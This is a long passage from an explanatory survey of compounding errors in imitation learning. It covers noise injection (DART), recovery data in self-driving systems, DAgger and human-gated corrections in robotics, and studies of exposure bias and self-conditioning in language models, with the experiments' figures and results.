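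1. The expert gives a first batch of demonstrations, and a first policy learns from them.
2. On demonstrations held back from training, the program compares the policy's action with the expert's in every state. It averages the products of these differences into a covariance matrix Σ̂, which shows how large the errors are in each control and which controls tend to err together.
3. The engineer guesses α, the total squared error that the finished policy will make over a run, and the program scales Σ̂ to match.
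4. The expert gives another batch while the program adds random noise with this covariance to every action.
5. The policy learns from all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

With π̂ for the current policy and π* for the expert, the two calculations are

Σ̂ = average of (π̂(s) − π*(s))(π̂(s) − π*(s))ᵀ

Σ = Σ̂ × α / (T × tr Σ̂)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which here is the expected squared error in one step. Suppose a robot arm's policy has a mean squared error of 0.04 at the shoulder and 0.01 at the elbow. The total is 0.05 per step, or 5 over 100 steps. If the engineer expects the finished robot's squared error to be three times as large on its own runs, α is 15, and the noise variance is 0.12 at the shoulder and 0.03 at the elbow. When there are only a few possible actions, the program instead replaces the expert's action with a random other one, as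 often as the policy disagreed with the expert.

The theory behind DART is weaker than the method. Laskey and colleagues bound the gap between the learner's loss on its own runs and its loss on the disturbed expert's runs by T√(D/2), where T is the number of steps in a run and D measures how much the two kinds of run differ. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the learner does something the expert never would, and they prove that noise makes it finite. But if the loss per step is at most 1, the gap cannot exceed T, so the bound is informative only when D is below 2, and the proof does not show that DART brings D below 2.

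### Walking figures and a mustard bottle

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. The experts were trained networks, and the learners had the same architecture. To make copying harder, the researchers kept only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. DART matched DAgger's reward on all four bodies, while plain cloning fell short on Walker and Humanoid.

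The two methods differed most during data collection. On Humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%. DAgger had to run half-trained policies that earned over 80% less than the expert, which could mean many falls on a real robot. DART also needed only a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained its policy after every demonstration.

The size of the noise seems to have mattered more than its direction. Noise with randomly chosen covariances performed about as well as DART when its trace was 0.5, but much larger or smaller noise could raise the learner's error drastically. Noise with a variance of 1 in every control did badly, but its trace was 3 on Hopper, 6 on Walker and Half-Cheetah and 17 on Humanoid, so it may have failed only because it was too strong.

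The second test used a real Toyota robot that had to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing other groceries aside. Four people with robotics experience each gave ten undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, and the researchers tested it 20 times. A trial succeeded if the robot identified the bottle and had a clear path to it.

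| Last 30 demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No noise | 49% |
| Noise at three times the first policy's squared error | 79% |
| Noise at six times the first policy's squared error | 72% |

Laskey and colleagues report a 62% average improvement over cloning, which is the gain from 49% to 79% expressed relative to the cloning score. They suspect the stronger noise was too much for the human demonstrators.

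Laskey and colleagues also say that noise adds nothing if the robot can represent the expert's policy perfectly and collects enough data. The simulated learners shared the expert's architecture, so they could represent its policy perfectly, but noise still helped because data was scarce. On the unstable systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, collecting enough data could be impossible, because a tiny copying error can double at every step.

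### Why undirected noise can be enough

Zhang and colleagues proved that a simpler method prevents this exponential growth under certain conditions. The engineer picks one noise level σ and never adjusts it to the learner. Half of the demonstrations have no added noise. In the other half, the engineer adds random noise to each of the expert's actions but records the action the expert intended. The noise is limited in size and equally likely to point in any direction.

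In the pair of look-alike systems described earlier, noise would push x away from zero. The expert would then respond differently in each system, so the recordings would no longer be identical.

It may seem wasteful to push in every direction when errors grow in only a few. But a learner's mistakes enter the system through the same controls as the noise, and the system then amplifies or damps both in the same way. For a small displacement d from the expert's path,

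next d ≈ (A + BK)d + Bv

Here A describes how the system carries a displacement forward, K describes how the expert's action responds to that displacement, and B describes how the controls move the system. The push v can be injected noise or a learner's mistake.

Suppose the controls push equally hard on two coordinates and, while the expert acts, a displacement shrinks by 10% per step along the first and 90% along the second. Random pushes of typical size σ spread the robot's position with a standard deviation of about 2.3σ along the first coordinate and 1.0σ along the second. A learner that makes the same small error e at every step, but otherwise corrects as the expert does, ends up 10e off course along the first and 1.1e along the second. The noise therefore gives the widest range of examples along the coordinate where mistakes build up most. It gives few examples in directions where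 it barely moves the robot, but the learner's mistakes also cause little displacement in those directions.

The resulting bound is

squared distance from the expert's path ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × squared copying error

Both errors are expected totals over a run, and the copying error is measured on the mixture of clean and noisy recordings. The multiplier grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. The system may be unstable on its own, but the expert must stabilise it in the strong sense described earlier. The system, the expert and the learner must also respond smoothly, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smoothly they do. A gripper making contact with an object breaks the smoothness condition, at least for a moment.

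The clean demonstrations are necessary too. Suppose the expert moves straight to a target and stops there. If the robot has many controls, random pushes nearly always leave it about σ from the target, so the noisy recordings contain almost no examples at the target itself. A learner could match the expert on every noisy recording and still do the wrong thing once it reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues proved that training on noisy runs alone cannot rule this out, however many there are, although in their example a single clean run would.

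Zhang and colleagues compared their fixed-noise recipe with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, using runs of 300 steps. DAgger and DART collected data in five rounds, retraining in between, while fixed noise needed only one round. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong fixed noise did much better than plain cloning and about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, it was more reliable than either. The researchers attribute DAgger's weaker result to poor runs by its half-trained policies, and DART's to shaping its noise too aggressively. They published the Humanoid comparison without error bars, so small differences may not be meaningful.

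This seems to contradict the poor results that Laskey and colleagues got with fixed noise, but they used much larger noise. Theirs had a total squared size of 6 on HalfCheetah and 17 on Humanoid, compared with 1 and about 0.06 for the strongest fixed noise that Zhang and colleagues used. The simulator versions and the experts also differed, so the comparison is rough.

In another HalfCheetah test, the result depended heavily on which actions were recorded as labels. At the strongest setting, the noise typically shifted each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The learner did better than plain cloning when the recordings kept the expert's intended actions, but failed badly when they kept the disturbed ones.

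### Moving the picture instead of the car

Engineers can also let the driver drive normally and alter the recording afterwards, as Pomerleau did with his shifted images. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how Nvidia did this with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras showed the road as it would look from a car to one side of the driver's path. Software produced other shifts and rotations by warping the nearest camera's image as if the ground were flat, which distorted cars, poles and trees. Each new image was labelled with the steering that would bring the car back to the right position within two seconds. The shifts and rotations varied twice as much as the researchers had measured in human drivers.

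*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes an earlier, much cruder trial in which the team attached three GoPro cameras to a car with suction cups and trained a network to recognise which camera had taken a picture. Each answer corresponded to a steering angle that led back to the centre.

The 2016 car, trained on less than 100 hours of data, steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues write that the car would slowly drift off the road without the added images, but they report no road results for a network trained without them.

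Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) made such a comparison in *ChauffeurNet*. Their network received a drawing of the scene from above, which made it easy to put the car somewhere else. They moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth curve back to the original path. These examples counted a tenth as much in training as real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

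The researchers then started simulated cars off-centre and at an angle on a curved road, in 20 variations. A network trained on about 60 days of real driving recovered in none of them. When the altered paths were added to its training, it recovered in the half with lower starting speeds. Adding penalties for collisions and for leaving the road did not raise that number by itself, but when the researchers also reduced the weight on imitation, the car recovered every time.

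With altered paths alone, though, the car still hit a parked vehicle in about half of another 20 scenarios, compared with 10% for the best version. The best version drove far better than plain cloning, but it predicted the human's path less accurately on ordinary recordings.

In both driving systems, as in ALVINN, a formula supplied the correction. Noise injection doesn't need one, because the expert supplies the correction.

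### Do sloppy experts teach better?

If disturbed demonstrations teach recovery, clumsy demonstrators might make better teachers than careful ones. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides a good test of this. Six people of varying skill controlled simulated robot arms, and the researchers sorted them into pairs called "better", "okay" and "worse". In the task Can, the robot moves a drink can between bins. In Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod. The table gives success rates in per cent for plain cloning and for a version with memory of earlier observations.

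| Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, memory | Square, plain | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 better | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 okay | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 worse | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 better, 100 worse | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 100 better, 100 okay | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| 200 from one experienced person | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

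With equal numbers of demonstrations, policies trained on the least skilled pair's demonstrations did worst in every column. Adding that pair's demonstrations to the best pair's made plain cloning worse but helped the policy with memory. That gain probably came from having more data, since adding the okay pair's demonstrations helped slightly more on Square. Two hundred demonstrations from one experienced person were better still, though one person's style is also more consistent.

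Unlike injected noise, a person's clumsiness is recorded as correct action. If a computer jerks the gripper away from the can, the recording contains only the person's attempt to bring it back. If the person's own hand slips, the slip is recorded as an expert action, and the learner copies it. The same kind of mislabelling caused the catastrophic HalfCheetah result.

Small amounts of mislabelling can help. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes models that learned step-by-step modular addition from demonstrations containing errors. In some settings, a little noise improved plain cloning or made it faster. With more noise and longer chains of steps, errors spoiled most demonstrations and performance fell.

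Newer projects try to teach recovery without also teaching the mistakes. Ge and colleagues have people set up a failure by hand, record only the short recovery, and then set up the next failure. Hu and colleagues treat recovery as a separate skill, which people demonstrate alongside the normal task. *RESample* (2025) uses a robot policy's own runs to find likely failures that the successful demonstrations miss. Adding recoveries from those failures raised the success rate by up to 12 percentage points while enlarging the dataset by no more than 20%.

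*SAFER* (2026) deliberately takes some of its simulated driving from half-trained policies that brake late, leave their lane and run red lights. An expert labels every state they reach, so the dataset includes the consequences of bad driving without presenting it as an example to imitate.

A robot can also keep its recovery skills in a separate policy. *Recova* (2026) reports that, in real-robot tests, using DAgger to train the main policy on its own runs raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding recovery skills raised it further to 87.5%.

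### Where noise does not help

Noise produces examples of recovery only when recovery is possible. If a push sends the ledge robot over the edge, the recording shows an expert standing on the ground. Noise weak enough to keep the expert on the ledge may still teach the robot how to regain its balance there. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with Humanoid, where a run ends when the figure falls over. They set their highest noise level so that the runs still lasted 80% of the maximum number of steps in total. *SAFER* includes staged events in which the car fails to brake, but triggers them only while the expert could still stop in time.

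The learner's errors may also be unlike the noise. Small random pushes to a robot arm rarely make it put a block in the wrong bowl, and small changes in steering don't send a car down the wrong road. Even when the errors are small, DART's covariance matrix records their size and direction but not whether they persist. In the example with two coordinates, a constant error took the learner 10e off course along the first coordinate, while random pushes of the same size spread the expert's positions by only 2.3e. The noise would have to be more than four times as strong to routinely push the expert that far. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) therefore uses a learned policy to disturb a human operator's commands, and concentrates on the disturbances that most affect whether the task succeeds.

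Nor does noise remove a misleading cue, as the video-game driving network with access to the car's recent path showed.

The theory also assumes that human experts choose the same action in a given state whether or not a machine is disturbing them, but a person might grip harder, slow down or start to anticipate the pushes. Such changes in behaviour may have caused the drop from 79% to 72% in the grasping test, but Laskey and colleagues did not measure them.

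Noise can also obscure what an expert is trying to do. Zeng and colleagues tried noise injection with their table-leg program, whose actions depended partly on hidden waiting times. A learner can normally infer the program's stage from its recent movements, but noise injection adds random pushes to those movements. The researchers therefore did not treat the experiment as a clean test of whether noise reduces the need for action chunking.

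*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds the noise to recorded states afterwards and generates a path back to the expert's route, so the noise doesn't disturb the expert. Its experiments used a path-planning program as the expert, so they don't show whether people give better demonstrations this way.

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) leaves the recordings unchanged and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a small displacement from a recorded state would grow under the learned policy. In a simulated room with seven obstacles, a drone trained this way needed fewer demonstrations to reach its best success rate than one trained with DART. The training program also had an exact model of how the drone moves, so the result is consistent with the proof that no algorithm can succeed on every unstable system from ordinary demonstrations alone.

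## Is it better to correct the learner's own mistakes?

Noise injection relies on a guess about what the learner will get wrong. The alternative is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do wherever it ends up. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task itself.
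3. The expert labels each state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

On the single-lane road, policy B would steer towards the verge in the first round, and the driver would label those frames with a turn back towards the centre. The next policy would then train on examples from the positions where policy B failed. The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

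### What the guarantee covers

The proof treats DAgger as a problem in online learning, where a learner must commit to a choice before finding out how it will be scored. Here the learner commits to a policy before anyone knows which states it will reach. Let ε_N be the error rate of the single policy that, in hindsight, best fits the expert's labels from all N rounds. If the loss has a suitable shape, the policies' average error on their own states exceeds ε_N by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/N. At least one of them must do as well as the average. Together with the earlier result on recoverability, this gives

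J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, ε_N = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the middle term is one wrong step. The quadratic bound for plain cloning allows 1,000 at the same error rate.

For the robot on the ledge, where u can be as large as T, the middle term becomes T²ε_N, which has the same form as the bound for cloning. The expert can label every state on the ground, but following those labels won't get the robot back up. Labels from just before the fall might still help it keep its balance, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

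The bound is also weak if no available policy can match the expert in all the collected states, because ε_N then stays high. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning it is shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. Linear models can meet that condition, but neural networks generally do not.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. A person supplied the correct steering, and a linear model learned to predict it from the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. The policy trained by plain cloning kept falling off however many laps of expert driving it received, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and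 never did after 15. The policy from an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from all rounds at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned Mario often got stuck right against one. More expert data didn't help. DAgger's Mario got stuck too, but it learned to get free because the expert then labelled those situations with the actions to take. After 20 rounds it travelled an average of 2,980 units through stages about 4,250 units long. When the expert also took half of the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, the average rose to 3,030, perhaps because Mario spent less of the early rounds stuck.

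The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous guess to help with the next. A model that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain was small, but the learner's mistakes affected only a small part of its input, because its guesses did not change the image of the next letter.

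### Giving the human the wheel

A half-trained policy could fail safely in these games, but a real car could hit something while its driver was supplying labels. The labels may also be poor because, in DAgger's simplest form, the car records the driver's steering without acting on it, so the driver can't feel whether a correction worked. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that switching control at random between the driver and the car is little better, because the car then seems slow to respond and people overcorrect. Pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting in the same way.

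Some systems let a program decide when the expert should act. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict whether the learner's action will be close enough to the expert's. LazyDAgger hands control to the expert when uncertainty rises above one threshold and returns it to the learner only when uncertainty falls below a lower one, which prevents rapid switching.

Kelly and colleagues let a person decide when to take over. In their method, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the learner drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The program records the person's actions only during this recovery and adds them to the training data.

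Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each policy started from 10,000 examples of normal driving and trained for five more rounds of up to 2,000 examples each. In about a kilometre of test driving, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither in a test with the same number of samples. They warn that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. They suspect that the human labels got worse.

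The takeovers also helped identify when the policy was likely to fail. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and measured how much their outputs differed whenever the human stepped in. They used the average difference from the last quarter of takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often when it started in a state where the difference was above the threshold as when it started in one where it was below.

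But a person has to notice the danger and react in time. If the car drifts for two seconds before the person takes over, the recording shows how to return but not how to avoid the drift. Ordinary DAgger would have labelled those two seconds as well. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) has people step in earlier. On a carrot-cooking task with 20 demonstrations, its method succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 48% for HG-DAgger. The method also trains on people's preferences, so the earlier timing may not explain the whole difference.

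### Six recoveries in a warehouse

*InfraVLA* (Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) shows how engineers can find examples of recovery in a policy's own runs. A wheeled robot has to reach a goal at the other end of a simulated warehouse while forklifts block some of the aisles. Four ceiling cameras can see the forklifts long before the robot's own camera can. A path-planning program supplied the demonstrations in pairs. Each pair had the same start and goal but different blocked aisles, so the two routes split at some point.

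After training on these demonstrations, the policy reached the goal in 77.8% of 72 test scenarios but took the shortest route in only 44.4%. It often crossed to another aisle when the one ahead was free. The planner had begun every crossing with the same slight turn at the same spot, so the policy had learned to continue any slight turn into a crossing, which is a form of the copycat problem.

The researchers collected recoveries only around the points where routes split:

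1. Place the robot on a demonstrated path near a split and let the policy drive.
2. Find the moment when it gets more than 50 centimetres from the path, and the last moment before that when it was within five.
3. Pick a random step between the two and have the planner take over there.
4. Let the planner drive until the robot is within five centimetres of the path again, and keep only this part.

If the robot leaves the path at step 12 and is half a metre away at step 20, the planner might take over at step 15. Because the takeover step is chosen at random, the data includes both small and large corrections. The policy's own wrong turns never enter the data as examples to copy.

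The policy then trained further, half on recoveries and half on demonstrations from around the splits. Six recoveries raised its success rate to 100% and the share of shortest routes to 91.7%. The same amount of extra training without recoveries left success at 75%. In the recoveries, a slight turn no longer meant that a crossing would follow, so the policy had to use the ceiling cameras. In a separate test on forklift arrangements absent from training, recoveries raised success from six to 16 of the 18 scenarios.

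Vierling and colleagues report that recoveries that began from staged positions instead of the policy's own failures made performance worse. They give no figures for that comparison, and each of their results comes from a single training run. They did not try the recovery stage on their real robot, where a person would have to replace the planner.

### Searching for a way back

Even six recoveries require an expert, and people can't watch every robot. Jain and colleagues built SAILOR, which learns to search for its own corrections. It starts with an ordinary cloned policy and adds three learned parts. A world model predicts what a sequence of actions will lead to, a reward model scores how much the predicted situations resemble the expert's, and a critic estimates how things will go after the plan ends.

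The cloned policy first proposes eight actions. The search program tries 256 variations on them in the world model, concentrates on the promising ones and repeats the process. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, and the search starts again from the new situation. A robot that has nearly missed a hook can compare several ways of moving the tool before it lets go.

To train these parts, SAILOR needs practice runs but no further human input. The reward model learns to tell the expert's runs from the learner's, and it keeps training as the learner improves so that it can detect new kinds of mistakes. From time to time, the cloned policy also learns from the search program's answers for recent situations, which is DAgger with the search program as the expert.

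On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, SAILOR beat a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. Giving the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations did not bring it level with SAILOR, and its performance stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations. SAILOR had the advantage of practice, but a reinforcement-learning method with five times as much practice also did worse than SAILOR, so practice alone does not explain the result.

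A learned reward model may contain errors that a search can exploit, but Jain and colleagues found no drop in performance when they increased the number of variations eightfold. They tested only in simulation, where failed practice runs cause no physical damage.

### Corrections and reinforcement learning together

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. According to *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), corrections alone were not enough because taking over disrupts the task, people's corrections vary in quality, and corrections do little to improve subtler aspects of performance such as speed. The company's method, RECAP, therefore also learns from what the robot does on its own.

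In RECAP, people mark each run as a success or a failure and may take over during some runs. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 100 steps and, ten steps later, predicts 70 rather than 90, the actions in between were good ones. RECAP uses these predictions to label every action as positive or negative, but always labels human corrections as positive. The robot's policy trains on all of the data with these labels as an extra input, and it receives the "positive" label when the robot is in use. It can therefore train on its failed runs without learning to repeat them.

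RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model before it learned from its own runs. It also roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. Success was above 90% on every main task except the varied laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours.

Corrections do not account for all of the improvement. When folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot completed 50% more items per hour after two rounds without corrections. In a stricter test, where the collar had to face up, 1,200 of the robot's own runs were enough to reach 97% success. For box assembly, each of two rounds included 360 corrected runs and 600 unaided ones. Output first fell and then doubled, but the experiment does not separate the effects of corrections and reinforcement learning.

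RECAP also reduces the work of retraining. DAgger's theory calls for more rounds on longer tasks, but Amin and colleagues found that one round was often enough for a large improvement. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that collecting data in batches lets engineers check each new policy before the next round. People still have to judge the runs, reset the scene and sometimes take over. *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that corrections are hard to collect in many places at once because they require robots and operators.

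*SimPT* (2026) automates the corrections in simulation. A motion planner resumes from saved states, and the program keeps the recoveries that succeed. *SimPT* also refines RECAP with two statistical techniques. On a real robot that plugged in a network cable, this refinement raised success from 72% to 96% (from 18 to 24 of 25 scenarios). In simulation, it raised success only from 76.5% to 79.4%. Both versions learned from corrections, so the refinement alone accounts for these gains.

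### When fixed noise is enough

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their noise theorem that the learner doesn't need to query the expert repeatedly. A learner that stays close to the expert's path only needs to know how the expert responds near that path, and a single round of data collection with small random pushes can show this. The expert stays in control throughout, which also avoids the danger of letting a half-trained policy control the system.

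Besides the smoothness and stability described earlier, the theorem requires that the expert's action depend only on the current state and that the learner be able to observe that state. Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues show that the noisy runs mainly serve to keep the learner near the path. Once there are enough of them, adding more makes little difference.

The Mario problem does not meet these conditions. Button presses are not small, smooth adjustments, and an occasional random press will rarely put an expert that jumps early up against a wall, whereas DAgger's learner got there through its own actions.

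DAgger can also help when a model can't fully match the expert. In the camera-based experiments by Song and colleagues, errors compounded less under DAgger than under cloning. The noise theorem guarantees little in this case, because its bound is a multiple of the copying error, which never becomes small.

On-policy data also has an advantage when the expert knows something the learner does not, as with the prize and the frog. Random pushes don't provide that advantage, because the informed expert still makes the choices.

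For a stable arm making smooth movements, noise may be enough. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much additional rounds of expert feedback would help. An engineer could start with noise, which is cheaper and safer, and then ask for corrections only where the trained robot still fails.

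## Do a language model's errors compound as it writes?

A language model writes by adding one token at a time to the text it already has. That text, called the prefix, is its state, and each token it adds is an action that leads to the next state. After the prompt, no outside disturbance changes the text, so only the tokens the model adds can lead to an unfamiliar state.

During training, the prefix always comes from a human writer. Even if the model would have chosen a different third word, it has to predict the fourth from the human's first three. Researchers call this form of behavior cloning teacher forcing. When the model writes on its own, its own words make up more and more of the prefix. The mismatch between these two situations is called exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to human prefixes. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*,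 credit the definition to a 2016 paper by Ranzato and colleagues, who also suggested that errors might accumulate. An odd word makes the prefix unfamiliar, which makes another odd word more likely.

### Why LeCun called language models doomed

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate at New York University. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. LeCun argued that each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula for an answer of n tokens:

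P(correct) = (1−e)^n

The same formula often appears as p^t, where p is the chance of getting one step right and t is the number of steps.

| Error rate per token | Correct after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The robot on the ledge has the same chance of still being on it after n steps, and the quadratic bound also allows for such a fall. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) expresses the decline as a half-life. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1%, it halves about every 700.

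The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that the model never corrects them. In an interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption".

Dropping either assumption can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000-token essay. If the errors are independent, 37% of its essays contain none, but if they come in bunches of ten, 90% contain none. To allow for self-correction, Miranda considers a model that can go off track and return at any token. If it has a 1% chance per token of going off track and a 10% chance of returning, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long it writes. Miranda proposes testing which pattern fits real systems in which a program checks the output, but reports no results.

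*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text unlike the training data can still be coherent and true. A model may write a sentence that no human would have written and still reach the right answer. So e should count only the tokens that spoil the answer, which may be far fewer than the tokens a human would not have chosen.

According to Brown University (2026), LeCun still saw language models as essentially a dead end in April 2026 and argued for systems that also learn from images, video and other kinds of data.

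### Early models recovered from bad text

If a model's own text makes what it writes next worse, it should write better after a human prefix than after one of its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a small transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it prefixes of both kinds and scored the next 20 words, mostly by how closely they resembled real text. Human prefixes improved the scores by at most about 1%, and the advantage did not grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 words to 60. Prefixes of 80 and 100 words gave similar results.

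Human raters agreed, scoring the writing 3.61 on a five-point scale after 60-word human prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own. Their ratings of how well each continuation fitted its prefix showed a gap of about 0.12 points at every prefix length, some of which probably reflects the poorer quality of the model-written prefixes.

He and colleagues then damaged human-written prefixes. Replacing 30% of the words at random lowered the model's score by about 10%, and shuffling the words lowered it slightly less. But as the model continued writing after a shuffled prefix, the drop in score shrank. They call this self-recovery and suspect that it prevents errors from building up.

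The test has limits, some of which He and colleagues point out. A model that ignored its prefix completely would pass. The scores also don't check facts. In one sample, the model continued its own biography of an air vice-marshal with grammatical sentences about an invented career, in which he was "chief flying instructor at Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters after the war.

Arora and colleagues found more drift. They had GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the human expert, and measured how far the two models' predictions diverged on the text the original GPT-2 had written. The total divergence grew with length at a rate they describe as near-quadratic. If errors did not accumulate, it would have grown only in proportion to length.

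The amount of accumulated error depended on how the program picked tokens from the model's probabilities. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, produced 70% more error than there would have been without accumulation. Random sampling produced 39% more, and sampling with extra randomness produced 25% more. Programs that always favoured probable tokens also tended to get stuck in loops, such as repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. Because the same model did much better with random sampling, Arora and colleagues attribute the loops to accumulated error rather than to poor prediction of single tokens.

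They also found that held-out loss correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error on human prefixes, but only weakly (0.40) with the error accumulated per token on the model's own text. A held-out test is therefore a poor measure of how errors accumulate in text, as it is in driving.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Even 70% more error is far below the quadratic ceiling, which would allow up to 512 times as much error in a text of 512 tokens. If the 39% for ordinary sampling built up steadily over those 512 tokens, it would be under 5% after 60, not far from the 1% to 3% that He and colleagues measured with different scores. These models did drift, but slowly, and they drifted most when the program always chose likely words. The stand-in expert may also be unreliable on text full of loops, since it learned from Wikipedia too.

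### Errors in the history lead to more errors

Prose allows many acceptable next words, but a calculation usually has only one right answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a simple calculation that required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from its length. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum that started at zero. If the first word was "apple", which stood for 12, and the second was "chair", which stood for −30, the correct answers would be 12 and then −18.

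All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. That would imply an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn if the error rate were constant, but mistakes were more common in later turns than in early ones.

The scoring makes this decline more surprising. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old mistake therefore could not lower the score again just by carrying over into later totals. Either the task got harder as the conversation grew longer, or earlier mistakes were causing new ones.

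To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Larger models were less affected by length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect after 100 correct turns. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It affected even the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

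They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the way models learn. Pretraining teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a page of incorrect sums is another incorrect sum. A model picks up the pattern of its own errors just as it picks up a pattern from correct examples in a prompt. The prize-or-frog mistake is related because there, too, a model draws the wrong conclusion from its own earlier output.

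Self-conditioning violates LeCun's independence assumption, but it does not change the chance of a flawless run, because it can only begin after the first error. After that error, it keeps the model making mistakes when the model could otherwise have returned to its normal accuracy. The harm from length, by contrast, makes flawless runs rarer than they would be if p were constant.

Reasoning before answering did eliminate self-conditioning. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to write out their thinking were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than likely continuations. The second is that the program deleted the thinking from earlier turns, and the new thinking did not refer back to earlier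 answers, so the model worked on each turn more independently.

Simpler remedies helped less. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to check their previous total at every turn helped Google's Gemma 3 models until the checks filled the space available for text, and then accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Taking a majority vote over many answers barely helped. Removing all but the last few turns from the conversation worked well, but only because this task needs nothing older than the latest total.

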